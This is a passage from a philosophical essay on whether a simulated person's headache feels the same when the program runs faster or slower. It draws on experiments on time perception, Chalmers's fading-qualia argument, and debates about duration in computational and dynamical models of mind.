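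Phillips applies his view to a case very like the closed run, the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's Speeded-Up Earth, where everything happens twice as fast as it does here. Phillips holds that a man on Earth and his counterpart there would have exactly the same awareness of duration. Peacocke used the case to argue the opposite, and Chalmers, in a reply to him, expressed sympathy with the view Phillips takes. If Phillips is right, the fast headache feels as drawn out as the slow one. That supports the part of the same-character claim that concerns awareness of duration, but not the part about how much the headache hurts. It is also not an independent argument for anyone who agrees with Peacocke that experience involves more than relative durations.

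### What happened when people fell from a tower

Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007), in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, tested whether frightened people see the world in slow motion. They reasoned that if time as a whole slowed down for a person, as in a slow-motion film, the person should be able to see details that are normally too brief to notice.

The participants wore a display on the forearm that alternated rapidly between a pair of digits and the negative image of those digits. People can read the digits at low rates, but above a sharp threshold the two images blend and the display looks uniform. The experimenters found each participant's threshold on the ground by shortening the cycle 6 milliseconds at a time until the person could no longer read the digits. For the 13 people they tested in daylight, the threshold averaged 47.4 milliseconds a cycle. They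 then set the cycle 6 milliseconds shorter than the person's threshold and dropped the person backwards from an amusement park tower into a net 31 metres below. The fall lasted 2.49 seconds.

Seven participants also estimated the length of the fall with a stopwatch. Before their own turn, they watched somebody else fall, then imagined the fall and timed it at 2.17 seconds on average. After their own fall, they replayed it in memory and timed it at 2.96 seconds, 36 percent longer.

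If their vision had sped up by the same 36 percent, a cycle of about 41 milliseconds would have looked like one of 56 milliseconds, which they could read comfortably. Stetson and colleagues calculated that people would then have identified 79 percent of the digits. They identified far fewer, and did no better than a comparison group who stayed on the ground. The researchers concluded that the slowing happens in recollection. In their view, fear leads the brain to store richer memories, and people later infer from them that the event took longer.

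The result is good evidence that fear did not speed up vision by anything close to 36 percent, but the experiment does not fully support the conclusion about memory. Phillips objects that time could feel slow during the fall without any improvement in eyesight. On his account only thought needs to speed up, and the wrist display did not measure thought. The stopwatch estimates don't settle the matter either, because they come from only seven people, who judged the duration afterward, and both explanations predict longer estimates.

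The disagreement has continued. Buckley (2014), in *Slow time perception can be learned*, lists four possible explanations of slow time. The senses may record more, the brain may sample more of what they record, it may process those samples faster, or memory may store more. He describes Arstila and Phillips as favouring faster processing, possibly along with more sampling. A 2026 review of research on athletes, *The mind's clock in sport*, still presents the free-fall result as an effect of emotion on memory. Scientific American's *Why Time ‘Slows’ When You’re in Danger* reports its author's poll of 280 people about such experiences. About 87 percent believed the slowing was real and happened at the time. The poll was unpublished when the article was written, and people who had only a vivid false memory of slow time would probably say the same.

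### Why accidents are poor evidence about execution speed

Accident reports in which time seems to stretch do not show that a headache would feel a thousand times longer to a closed digital mind running a thousand times faster. A falling climber is more like the upload with a camera than like the person in the closed room, because the climber's thoughts speed up while the fall still takes one second. On the Arstila and Phillips account, the feeling comes entirely from this mismatch between thoughts and outside events, which is absent in the closed run.

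The climber's brain does not change speed as a whole, either. The free-fall experiment found no sign that vision sped up, and even if thought did, the heart and muscles might not have sped up by the same amount. An accident could then change the relative speeds of a person's parts, as cooling one area of a finch's brain does. If Stetson and colleagues are right that the effect arises in memory, perhaps nothing in the climber sped up.

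The free-fall result cannot show that speed makes no difference to experience either, because the experiment did not change the speed of anyone's whole brain.

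## Stating what experience must depend on for the argument to work

No experiment has sped up every process in a brain by the same factor, and even if one did, the person's reports in a closed run would be the same at every speed. The same-character claim therefore has to rest on a general principle about what determines experience. In the five-step argument, that principle is step 4, the order-only premise, which the no-noticing claim cannot replace.

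### Differences that nobody can notice

Two experiences can differ even if the person who has them can't tell. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, points out that there may be nine shades between a dark red and a slightly darker one, so close together that nobody can distinguish any two neighbours. If a person can distinguish the two ends of the series, at least one pair of neighbours must look slightly different to them, although they can't detect it. Otherwise the two ends would look alike.

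Experiences can also differ in ways that memory does not reveal. Mogensen compares six minutes of pain with one minute of pain accompanied by false memories of five earlier minutes of pain. In the last minute, the sufferer cannot tell which of these happened, but the first case clearly contained more pain.

A defender could try to close the gap by adding the premise that two experiences never differ unless the person could notice the difference. The shades of red count against this premise, as do newborns, who can presumably feel more or less pain without forming any beliefs about it.

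Chalmers relies on the weaker and more plausible principle that a rational person who is paying attention can notice a significant change in their experience. But this principle applies to a change that one person lives through. In the headache case, each run is entirely slow or entirely fast, so nobody has both headaches and compares them. To apply the principle to speed, a defender would have to change the speed during the headache.

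### Why physicalism is not enough

A supervenience premise fills the gap. If experience supervenes on a set of facts that are the same in both runs, then the experience is the same in both, whether or not anyone could have noticed a difference. The difficulty is choosing the right set of facts.

Physicalism, taken here as the view that experience supervenes on the physical facts, is too weak for the argument. It implies that two physically identical runs contain the same experience, but the slow and fast runs differ physically, because each state of the headache lasts a tenth of a millisecond on the ordinary hardware and a tenth of a microsecond on the fast hardware. A physicalist can therefore hold that the two headaches feel different because their states differ in duration.

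Chalmers separates two questions about the laws that connect physical processes to experience. The first is whether they hold in every conceivable world or only in worlds with the same laws of nature as this one. The second is which physical properties appear in them. Step 4 is an answer to the second question, so being able to imagine a headache that fades as the hardware speeds up is no objection to it. Chalmers notes that people can also imagine a world in which Einstein's theory of relativity is false, and that this does not refute the theory. Likewise, a defender's inability to imagine how speed could affect a headache does not show that it has no effect.

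### Three premises about duration

Let d(n) be the number of seconds the hardware spends in state n. There are at least three views about how experience might depend on these durations.

- **The order-only premise:** experience supervenes on the order of states and the causal dependences between them, and the values of d(n) play no part.
- **The ratio premise:** experience may also depend on how long each state lasts relative to the others, d(m)/d(n), but not on durations in seconds.
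- **The seconds premise:** experience may depend on the values of d(n) themselves.

A tune has rough counterparts to each of these in the order of its notes, its rhythm and its tempo. If a pianist plays the right notes in the right order but gives them random lengths, listeners may not recognise the tune. If the pianist keeps the relative lengths and plays everything twice as fast, they probably will. Someone who accepts the ratio premise but thinks durations in seconds play no role thinks an experience may depend on its rhythm but not on its tempo.

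A third run of the headache distinguishes the premises. In this mixed run, the operators run the first three million steps at ordinary speed, which takes five minutes. They then switch to the fast hardware, which completes the other three million in 0.3 seconds. Suppose the pain throbs, and each throb takes 10,000 steps. Every throb lasts one second in the ordinary run and one millisecond in the fast run. In the mixed run, a throb lasts one second before the switch and one millisecond after it.

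| Premise | Ordinary and fast runs | Ordinary and mixed runs | Fast and mixed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-only | Same experience | Same experience | Same experience |
| Ratio | Same experience | May differ | May differ |
| Seconds | May differ | May differ | May differ |

The ratio premise implies that the ordinary and fast runs contain the same experience, because dividing every duration by 1,000 leaves the ratios unchanged. It does not imply this for the mixed run, in which an early throb lasts a thousand times as long as a late one. The seconds premise implies only that two runs with the same states and the same durations contain the same experience, so it cannot show that experience stays the same when the speed changes.

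Because the seconds premise is worded "may differ" rather than "differ", a person can accept it without claiming that the fast headache feels different. Speed might have no effect below a certain limit, or too small an effect to matter.

The durations in the ratio premise have to be the hardware's. On the simulated clock, a throb takes one second in all three runs, because the program calculates the clock's reading from the number of steps. If the premise used simulated durations, it would treat the three runs alike and be no different from the order-only premise.

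Step 4 is therefore stronger than it needs to be for the original pair of headaches. A defender could replace it with the ratio premise and still conclude that the uniformly faster headache feels the same. The ratio premise has the advantage of allowing that timing might matter to experience.

But a defender who retreats to the ratio premise can no longer argue that an unnoticeable difference is no difference. The person in the mixed run can't notice the switch either. They still groan at the same simulated times, and afterwards they say that every throb lasted a second. If their inability to notice shows that speed makes no difference in the fast run, it shows the same in the mixed run, and the order-only premise follows. The defender therefore needs some other reason to think that relative durations matter.

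One possible reason is a mirroring principle that Mogensen attributes to Phillips, on which an experience that represents a temporal property must have that property itself. For example, an experience of change requires a change in experience. If the principle applied to durations in seconds, an experience of a one-second throb would have to last one second, so the fast headache could not contain one. But Phillips also thinks that people perceive durations only relative to one another and to the thoughts that accompany them. The principle therefore requires the right ratios, which the fast run has, and not the right number of seconds.

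On this version of the view, even the mixed run might be almost the same as the ordinary one. The person's thoughts and the throbbing speed up together at the switch, so each throb keeps its usual relation to the thoughts around it both before and after. Only an experience that spans the switch would contain the wrong ratios. Anyone who uses the ratio premise therefore has to say how far apart two states can be before their relative duration stops mattering. If the limit is about a second's worth of steps, the switch affects a tiny part of the headache, but if there is no limit, it could affect all of it.

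The choice between the first two premises also matters in practice, because a real computer does not spend exactly the same time on every step. A step in which many neurons fire, for example, may involve more work. This unevenness does not affect the experience under the order-only premise, but under the ratio premise it might, even in a run at ordinary average speed. If the ratio premise is true, operators who wanted to reproduce the headache exactly on faster hardware would also have to reproduce the pattern of long and short steps.

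### Whether functional organization includes duration

Functionalists might hope to avoid this choice because they already have a view about what experience depends on. Chalmers defines a functional organization by its components, the possible states of each, and rules for how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on any inputs. This definition includes the order of the states but not how long a component stays in each one. The toy machine, with its number x, counter and memory, therefore has the same functional organization at one step a second and at a thousand.

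Chalmers defends a principle of organizational invariance, according to which any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have exactly the same kind of experiences. He calls such systems functional isomorphs and includes systems that run much faster or slower than the original. If he is right on both points, the same-character claim follows.

Clock time can re-enter the definition in two places. Chalmers requires functional isomorphs to be in corresponding states at the time in question, because otherwise his sleeping twin would share his organization without sharing his experiences. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, states the requirement more generally, as corresponding states at corresponding times. It is obvious which times correspond for two brains running at the same speed, but not for the two headaches.

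If times in the two runs correspond when the laboratory clock shows the same interval since the start, the runs are not functional isomorphs, and the principle of organizational invariance does not apply to them. After 0.3 seconds, for example, the fast run has reached step 3,000,000 and the headache is half over, while the slow run has reached step 3,000 and the headache has barely begun. If times instead correspond when the runs have completed the same number of steps, the runs are in the same state at all corresponding times, and the principle implies that their experiences are the same.

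Clock time can also enter through behaviour, because Chalmers wants a description detailed enough to determine what a system is disposed to do. If the operators gave the simulated person a camera, the person on the fast hardware could react to outside events much sooner than the person on the ordinary hardware. So even while both are shut in the closed room, their dispositions differ if time is measured in seconds, but not if it is measured in steps, since each would respond in the same way to the same inputs arriving at the same steps.

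The speed argument needs the reading in steps both times. Chalmers evidently has something like this reading in mind, since he counts a much slower system as an isomorph. But a defender who adopts it has already assumed that duration in seconds doesn't matter, so they can't use the definition as evidence for that claim. The evidence has to come from Chalmers's separate arguments for the principle, which involve gradually replacing a brain's parts.

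In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen finds the same difficulty in the claim that the two runs are "subjectively indistinguishable". He takes this to mean that at no point in either experience could the subject know, from the experience itself, that the experience has a feature the other lacks at the same point. Whether the headaches meet this condition depends on what counts as the same point. Matching points by the laboratory clock seems to assume that objective duration matters, and matching them by subjective time seems to assume that subjective duration does, so neither side can settle the dispute by choosing how to match them.

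### The argument from computation

Some people support the order-only premise by appealing to the theory of computation. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. The rules and the starting configuration determine the whole sequence of configurations that follows. Nothing in the model represents the time between one configuration and the next. Weiskopf (2004) writes in *The Place of Time in Cognition* that "Turing Machine time is just order". It makes no sense to ask how long the machine spent in its 209th state, or what it was doing between steps 54 and 55.

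The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* illustrates the argument with an abstract machine that engineers build first from silicon, then from slower vacuum tubes, and then from even slower pulleys and levers. All three devices carry out the same computation. So if the mind is a computation, the argument goes, how fast it runs cannot affect the character of the mind.

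Mogensen, who sets out this argument in order to reject it, says that it "fetishizes" a well-known limitation of abstract models. Turing left elapsed time out of the Turing machine, and a theorist who concludes that elapsed time makes no difference to experience is mistaking an omission from the model for a fact about the mind. Similarly, the London Underground map shows the order of the stations on each line but is no guide to the distances between them. This doesn't matter to someone working out which station comes next, but it matters a great deal to someone planning to walk, and neither can tell from the map alone which questions it is safe to use it for.

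The objection shows that the argument from computation needs a premise that the Turing model doesn't supply, namely that the model includes everything relevant to experience. It does not show that this premise is false. Chalmers, for example, has arguments independent of the model that experience depends on the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts, and he thinks computational descriptions are useful because they capture such patterns. If his arguments succeed, he has a reason to think that the model can leave out elapsed time without leaving out anything relevant to experience.

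Someone can also accept that the mind is computational without accepting the missing premise. In *The Resilience of Computationalism*, Piccinini distinguishes a strong form of this view, on which computation alone explains everything about the mind, from a weaker form, on which computation is an important part of the explanation of most mental processes. He thinks few people, if any, hold the strong form, because features such as consciousness seem to involve something more. On the weaker form, the two headaches could involve the same computation and still differ in whatever else is needed to produce a headache.

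### The dispute over time in models of the mind

In a separate debate in cognitive science, the philosopher Tim van Gelder and the cognitive scientist Robert Port also complained, in 1995, that computational models leave out time. They advocated the dynamical approach, which describes the mind with equations for quantities that change over time, as physicists describe a pendulum. They argued that mental processes happen in real time, so an adequate theory must describe how they unfold as well as which ones occur. They also thought it futile to add timings to a model that began without any.

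Weiskopf finds two claims in this. The first is that the mind is in a different state at every instant, so a model with separate steps must miss infinitely many of them. He answers that the brain's physical state does change from instant to instant, as muscle fibres contract and chemicals spread across the gaps between neurons, but that many slightly different physical states may count as the same mental state. The second claim is that the speed at which the mind goes through its states matters. Weiskopf readily accepts this, since a listener who takes too long to work out one sentence will miss the next.

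But he thinks defenders of computation can cope with the second claim by adding assumptions about how long the brain takes to perform each basic operation. Researchers can then check these assumptions against people's performance on other tasks and what is known about neurons. Dynamical theorists do much the same. Decision Field Theory, a dynamical model of how people choose between options, has a parameter for the time a person needs to compare one pair of possible outcomes. Its creators set this parameter by fitting the model to data.

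Piccinini goes further and argues that time is missing only from some descriptions of computations, not from the computations themselves. He notes that differential equations, which dynamical theorists favour, have the same gap. An equation for a quantity's rate of change contains a variable t, but it does not specify how long anything takes until someone gives t a unit, such as seconds or years. With that unit, the equation describes change in real time, and a theorist can likewise assign durations to a computer's steps.

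Each of the three premises matches a kind of description. A list of states gives their order. A differential equation without a unit of time also gives relative durations. Only an equation with a unit gives durations in seconds. So a theorist who moves from Turing machines to dynamical equations has a reason to take the ratio premise more seriously than the order-only premise, but no reason yet to think that seconds matter.

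According to Weiskopf, the philosopher Andy Clark suggested as a compromise in 1998 that the timing of a brain process could be part of what makes it carry a particular piece of information. For instance, a rhythm in a group of neurons might act as a symbol. A program that reproduced only the order of the neurons' activity might then leave out some of the symbols. The simulated person's program does reproduce the rhythm in one sense, because it records how many steps separate one spike from the next. Clark's proposal leaves open whether the physical rhythm of the hardware also matters, which is the point on which the order-only and ratio premises differ.

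Mogensen cites all three replies, which were meant to defend computational theories against van Gelder and Port. They do that fairly well, but they don't rescue the argument from computation. If adding durations makes a computational model more complete, the original model was incomplete, which was Mogensen's point. A defender of the order-only premise must also claim that the added durations are irrelevant to experience.

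The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn held a view of thought that comes closer to this. Weiskopf illustrates it with the example of dividing 256 by 16 in one's head. Each calculation takes a certain time, but on Pylyshyn's view that time is a property of the brain or machine doing it. Even if every possible thinker took exactly two seconds, taking two seconds would not be part of what it is to divide 256 by 16.

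This is convincing for arithmetic, because people identify a sum by its numbers and its steps. It is less convincing for a headache, because people identify a headache by how it feels, and whether that feeling depends on the time it takes is what is in dispute. Pylyshyn's view was about the states that explain thinking and problem-solving, so someone could accept all of it and still deny the order-only premise about experience.

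### Two brains at different speeds

In an online exchange with Mogensen, Michael St. Jules, who writes about the ethics of animal and digital minds, suggested repairing the argument by dropping computation altogether and imagining two identical brains in which the same physical events occur, but twice as fast in one as in the other. In the faster brain, nerve signals travel at twice the speed and the time between firings is halved. In St. Jules's view, any plausible theory of consciousness and value should treat what happens in the two brains as equally good or bad. Computational theories are only one group of theories that treat them this way.

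He conceded that such a pair of brains might be physically impossible, leaving aside the effects of relativity, but he did not think the right theory of consciousness should depend on whether one could exist.

Mogensen replied that his objection applies to more than models of computation such as Turing machines. Any model that lists mental states in order but omits their durations is incomplete, because experience happens in time. Inferring from such a model that duration is irrelevant is the same mistake. He stressed that he was arguing only that this inference is a bad reason to think the two brains have equal value, not that their value differs.

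St. Jules then asked which observation or intuition about consciousness a model without durations fails to explain. Mogensen answered that it fails to explain just the fact that experience unfolds in time. He thought this fact clearly mattered to explaining consciousness, though he accepted that people might doubt whether clock time matters ethically.

St. Jules's example is stronger than this exchange makes it look, because it doesn't depend on a model that leaves out durations. The two brains share every relative duration, including the ratio between the length of a spike and the gap before the next one, so someone can accept the ratio premise and still judge them alike. That person's theory includes a good deal of timing and leaves out only a special role for absolute duration. Mogensen would need a reason to think the theory should include one.

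The fact that experience unfolds in time doesn't provide one, because the fast headache also unfolds in time, over 0.6 seconds. A process such as a game of chess can need some time without needing any particular amount.

St. Jules presents the two brains as a case on which any plausible theory should agree, but someone who thinks duration in seconds matters will not. His example makes that position look strange, especially when the speeds differ only by a factor of two, but it gives no independent argument against it. He also moves straight to the value of what happens in the two brains, so he relies on the same-amount claim as well as the same-character claim.

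### What a defender of real-time dynamics would have to show

Some theorists think that the actual pace of physical processes is part of what makes a mind. Van Gelder later divided the dynamical view into the claim that minds are dynamical systems and a claim about how scientists can understand them, and he thought that only long empirical research would settle how far the view is true. In a 2025 paper, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defended biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on properties of living things. A biological naturalist can say that a living brain's chemistry proceeds at rates set by physics, and that nobody can stop it between one state and the next and restart it later. On this view, a sequence of states is something that scientists abstract from the process, and the process's speed may be as essential to it as its material.

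The way iron oxidises makes this idea somewhat plausible. Rusting iron combines with oxygen slowly and feels cold, while fine iron filings can combine with it so quickly that they burn and give off light. Someone who knew only that the metal was oxidising would miss this difference. But the filings glow because they produce heat faster than they lose it. This depends on how the two rates compare, which would stay the same if both changed by the same factor.

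Much of the evidence that timing matters to minds concerns the speed of one process relative to another. Van Gelder and Port give tennis as an example of a task that needs continuous, well-timed states. A player who thought at half speed would miss the ball, but in a closed run the ball slows down too. Weiskopf describes experiments by the neuroscientist Scott Kelso in which people move both index fingers back and forth in time with a metronome. At low rates they can keep the fingers in step or alternate them. Above a certain rate they tend to switch suddenly to one of the two patterns. The metronome's rate seems to control the change, but the metronome speeds up while the person's nerves and muscles do not. A simulated person would switch at the same setting of a simulated metronome, whatever the execution speed.

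Brain rhythms raise the same problem. Mogensen cites a 2020 experiment by Mioni and colleagues, who applied weak alternating currents to people's heads to speed up or slow down the alpha rhythm, which normally has 8 to 12 cycles a second. This changed how long they judged a stimulus to last. The result is evidence that the rhythm's speed relative to other processes matters, but not that the number of cycles per second would matter if every other process sped up or slowed down by the same factor.

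A biological naturalist also has to separate the effect of speed from the effect of material. In his paper on the fading qualia argument, Mogensen sketches a theory on which an experience is identical to a certain large-scale pattern of activity in neural tissue, much as water is H2O in liquid form. On that theory, the simulated person has no headache at any speed, because the computer contains no neural tissue. This is incompatible with the speed argument's assumption that the headache is real in the ordinary run, but it doesn't settle whether speed matters. St. Jules's pair of living brains is a better test. If the faster brain contains the same pattern in the same kind of tissue, the theory implies that it has the same experience, unless the definition of the pattern includes a duration in seconds.

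To defeat the same-character claim with the seconds premise, a theorist would have to name a process whose length in seconds affects experience even when every ratio stays the same, and say how large a change in speed would alter experience. Because the simulated person gives identical reports in every closed run, the evidence would have to come from a theory that already explains the experiences of ordinary people.

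Suppose such a theory required a pattern of brain activity to last at least 50 milliseconds before it produced pain. In the fast headache, the pattern would have to last at least 500,000 steps, or 50 seconds by the simulated clock. A rival theory could instead require the pattern to last fifty times as long as a neuron's spike, which takes about a millisecond. The two theories make nearly the same predictions for an ordinary brain, but only the first implies that speeding up the whole brain could take the pain away.

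## Changing the speed a little at a time

If pain needs a pattern of brain activity that lasts 50 milliseconds, a fast enough run has no pain in it, but the person in that run still reports a headache. Chalmers faced a similar difficulty in 1995 when he asked whether a silicon copy of a brain would feel what the original feels, since the copy would say that it did either way. He imagined changing one brain into the other in tiny stages and asked what the brains in the middle would experience. If every answer except "the same as before" is hard to believe, that is some reason to think the original and the copy have the same experience. A defender of the same-character claim can try this method on speed.

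### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers starts by supposing that he is wrong, and that a silicon system called Robot has the same functional organization as a certain person but no experience. A long series of brains links the person to Robot, each with one more chip and one fewer neuron than the last. Every chip responds to incoming signals exactly as the neuron it replaced did, so all the brains produce the same behaviour.

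The person is at a basketball game, surrounded by shouting fans and bright red and yellow uniforms, and has a throbbing headache. Robot is in the same situation but experiences nothing. The experience must disappear somewhere along the series, and Chalmers sees two ways this could happen.

The first possibility is that experience disappears suddenly. One brain in the series would have full, vivid experience, and the next, with one more neuron replaced by a chip, would have none. A technician could then turn a whole field of experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. Chalmers thinks this would require a break in the laws of nature unlike any other that scientists know of, at an arbitrary point in the series.

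The other possibility is that the experience fades. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is about halfway along. Joe sees a tepid pink where the original person sees bright red, hears the crowd as a distant rumble, and feels only the mildest twinge instead of the headache. But he still exclaims over the bright uniforms and may even complain about the noise. Joe is awake, rational and paying attention, yet he is wrong about everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, because rational people can generally judge their own experiences accurately. Experience does fade when someone falls asleep, for instance, but then the person's abilities and beliefs change with it.

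The philosopher John Searle suggested that a patient in this position might know what was happening. As the chips went in, the patient would go blind and want to cry out, but would hear their own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could support the patient's new beliefs, because the remaining neurons work as they always did and the chips only copy the ones they replaced.

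If sudden loss and fading are both implausible, then Robot probably has experiences. Chalmers calls this a plausibility argument. He doesn't say that either possibility involves a contradiction, and he grants that an opponent can accept one of them despite its implausibility.

Chalmers also denies that the argument is a version of the paradox of the heap, in which taking away one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, so a single grain must be a heap too. An argument of that kind would depend on the premise that one neuron never makes a difference. Chalmers allows that experience might fade by tiny degrees, and objects only to what this would mean for someone like Joe.

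### A switch between two circuits

Even if this argument succeeds, it shows only that Robot has some experience, and Robot might still see blue where the person sees red. The brains in between might then see shades of purple. They would see as many vivid, distinct colours as they claimed to, so none of them would be badly mistaken the way Joe is.

Chalmers has a second argument for this case. He picks out the brains with 10 percent chips, 20 percent chips and so on. Red and blue are so different that the experiences of at least one neighbouring pair of these brains must differ enough for a person who had both to notice. He then imagines taking the chip circuit responsible for that difference and installing it in someone's head as a backup, with a switch. The apple on the desk looks red while the person's neurons are in use, and blue when the switch is flipped to the chips.

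Each time someone flips the switch, the colours the person sees change. But the person's functional organization is unaffected, so the person says nothing and forms no new belief. A rational person is therefore staring at an apple without noticing that its apparent colour keeps changing. In 1995 Chalmers found this even harder to accept than Joe's condition, but according to Mogensen, he has since come to think the fading argument is stronger than this one.

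Chalmers adds a warning for anyone willing to accept dancing colours. The molecules in a living brain change constantly while its functional organization stays the same. If experience depended on such details, everyone's colours might be dancing now. People dismiss this idea because they trust themselves to notice large changes in their experience, but someone who accepts dancing colours can no longer dismiss it for that reason.

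### Raising the clock rate one percent at a time

Chalmers mentions speed near the end of the paper, as a small loophole. A circuit won't work in a brain that runs much faster or slower than it does. A technician could first adjust the circuit's speed to match, but the adjustment itself might change the experience. Chalmers grants that this is coherent, but says it would be "quite arbitrary" for speed to have this effect when nothing else could. This reply will persuade only people who already accept that nothing else could have this effect.

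*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a bioethics thesis posted on a forum, comes closer to an argument about speed. It assumes that a mind's conscious reactions accompany the corresponding brain functions, then imagines slowing all those functions down, by magic if necessary. If experience kept its old pace, it would become "jet lagged", and a person might experience a conversation before it took place. The thesis concludes that experience must slow down with the functions. This is a good reason to think that experience keeps pace with the program, but it doesn't rule out a headache becoming fainter when the program slows down.

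A gradual argument is better suited to that possibility. Chalmers doesn't give one for speed, so this one adapts his argument about neurons. The operators run the ten-minute headache 696 times in a closed room, numbering the runs from 0 to 695 and making each run 1 percent faster than the last. The final run is about 1,008 times as fast as the first (1.01^695). Every run passes through the same six million states.

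| Run | Speed relative to run 0 | Length of headache | Length of a 5,000-step pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 600 s | 500 ms |
| 231 | 9.96 | 60.2 s | 50.2 ms |
| 232 | 10.06 | 59.6 s | 49.7 ms |
| 347 | 31.6 | 19.0 s | 15.8 ms |
| 695 | 1,008 | 0.595 s | 0.496 ms |

If there is no headache in run 695, as a critic might say, then the headache must either disappear between two runs whose speeds differ by 1 percent or fade gradually across the runs. If it fades, the person in run 347 might have only a twinge, but they still groan, press their hands to their temples and think that the pain is terrible. They cannot secretly realise that the pain has nearly gone, as Searle's patient would, because the list of states contains no such thought.

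### Whether the headache could vanish at a threshold

The 50-millisecond theory gives the critic a reason to choose sudden disappearance. If the pattern that produces pain takes 5,000 steps, it lasts just over 50 milliseconds in run 231 and just under in run 232, so the headache vanishes between them. The theory explains why it vanishes there, so this cutoff is less arbitrary than one set at a particular neuron. But the theory doesn't explain why the limit should be perfectly sharp. If pain instead weakened as the pattern became shorter than about 50 milliseconds, then in some runs the person would have a faded headache and be wrong about it.

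Aides argues in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia* that sharp thresholds are common in nature. If someone cuts a rope fibre by fibre, at some point it breaks and the vase hanging from it falls. Light knocks electrons out of a metal only if its frequency is high enough, although frequency varies continuously. Chalmers had already replied to examples like the rope. He says that large effects of small changes generally arise from many smaller, gradual ones, and that in the fundamental laws discovered so far, one quantity depends smoothly on another. The electron is a harder case, because it either leaves the metal or doesn't. But its spare energy still varies smoothly, and light just above the threshold frequency frees electrons with almost none. If a headache behaved in the same way, it would be very faint just past its threshold.

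Mogensen discusses a mathematical version by the philosophers Sebastián and Martínez. They let H stand for the vividness of experience and L for a quantity that depends on the number of active neurons, and suppose that

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵.

When L is slightly above −0.25, vividness (H) can remain steady at about 0.71. When L drops slightly below −0.25, the only steady value is zero, so a tiny loss of neurons makes vividness collapse. Mogensen objects that no positive reason has been given to think vividness obeys an equation like this. He adds that H still passes through every value on its way down, and that the equation doesn't determine how quickly it falls. To apply the equation to speed, a critic would need evidence that L depends on the clock rate. It remains possible that a headache would stop at some threshold speed, but for now that is only a guess.

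### Switching speeds during one headache

Speed might also change the headache without making it fade. Suppose felt duration shrinks in proportion to clock time, so a throb in run 695 feels about a thousandth as long as one in run 0. The person says each throb feels as long as a tick of the clock on the wall, and this is true, because the tick feels shorter too. Like the brains that see purple, the people in the middle of this series are not badly mistaken about anything, so the gradual argument doesn't rule this out.

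The operators can respond by alternating speeds within a single run, with one throb at ordinary speed and the next a thousand times faster. The headache has 600 throbs of 10,000 steps each, so 300 last one second and 300 last one millisecond, and the whole run takes 300.3 seconds. If speed makes a large difference to how a throb feels, the headache alternates between two feelings. But the sufferer, who is attending to little else, reports a perfectly regular throb.

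In one respect this works better than the original, because the operators don't have to replace anything. They can change the clock rate of one machine, which keeps the same program and memory throughout. Chalmers replaces only about a tenth of the brain at a time, because if he replaced half, a critic could say that the switch created a new person with nothing to compare. Using one machine also means that no second circuit can drift out of step with the first. Aides thinks that chance events in a real brain could make the neurons and their backup develop differently, so the person might notice the switches between them.

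But switching the speed affects the whole mind, whereas the switch in Chalmers's case changes only part of vision and leaves the person conscious throughout. If fast runs contain no experience, the person has none during every second throb. Mogensen cites research suggesting that ordinary consciousness may also come in separate frames with gaps between them. People would not notice such gaps, because they are not conscious during them. The person with the headache would remember 600 throbs after feeling only 300, which is odd, but less odd than overlooking a change in a pain they are having. The switching argument is therefore weak against the view that a fast enough mind feels nothing, and is better suited to opposing the view that speed changes what the pain is like.

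Switching speeds partway through a run also changes how long the throbs last relative to one another. People who accept the ratio premise can therefore reject the switching argument and still hold that experience has the same character when the whole run is uniformly faster.

### How a change of speed differs from a change of material

Joe and the original person say the same things at the same moments, so they can sit in the same stadium. The person in run 347 says the same things as the person in run 0 at the same steps, but not at the same moments.

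The speed argument is therefore limited to closed runs. At a real basketball game, a mind running 31.6 times faster than normal would see the players move very slowly, and would say so. Its beliefs would change with its speed, as a drowsy person's beliefs change with their experience, so it would notice a change in experience. Chalmers's argument doesn't need this restriction, because a chip that works at the same rate as a neuron can work in any surroundings where the neuron can.

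Counting in steps also gives the critic a reply that isn't available in the neuron case. Joe is wrong about his experience only if he has beliefs about it, and Chalmers takes beliefs to depend on how a system functions. Someone who thinks that experience depends on duration in seconds could think the same of belief. On that view, the fast program may only act as if it believes that its head hurts, in which case it isn't mistaken. This position is consistent but hard to accept, because the person in run 347 solves problems, makes plans and changes their mind for good reasons, and it is difficult to see what else having beliefs would require.

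The gradual argument is much weaker as support for the same-amount claim. Suppose clock time is the right measure of how much pain there is. The amount then falls by about 1 percent from each run to the next, from 600 seconds' worth to 594 and eventually to 0.595, with no sudden drop. Nobody in the series is wrong about their pain either, because they correctly judge that it throbs, is severe and lasts ten minutes by the clock on the wall. The argument depends on a conflict between what people feel and what they judge, and a change in amount alone need not produce one.

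In a note, Mogensen describes Nick Bostrom's related suggestion that Joe's experience has the same quality as the original person's but there is less of it, just as there is less pain when fewer people are in pain. Mogensen objects that this doesn't explain how the series ends. Either the quality never changes and Robot is conscious, or the experience vanishes suddenly at the last neuron. The objection doesn't apply to speed, because the series of runs has no last step at which the experience could vanish. However many times the operators raise the speed by 1 percent, the headache still takes some time.

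### One step per century

The operators can also slow the headache down. If they start at 10,000 steps a second and divide the speed by 1.01 at each change, the speed falls below one step per century after 3,124 changes. At one step per century, a single throb takes a million years and the whole headache takes 600 million.

The gradual argument sets no limit on how slowly a mind can run and still have the same experience. Physics doesn't set one either. *The Subject in Subjective Time* points out that limits such as the speed of light restrict how fast a mind can run but not how slowly. A critic could propose that states must occur within a second or so of each other to belong to one experience. But then the headache would have to vanish suddenly at some rate, or fade while the person went on complaining. So a defender who uses the argument to show that the thousandfold headache is real has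 to accept the 600-million-year headache too, and many people will think this counts against the argument.

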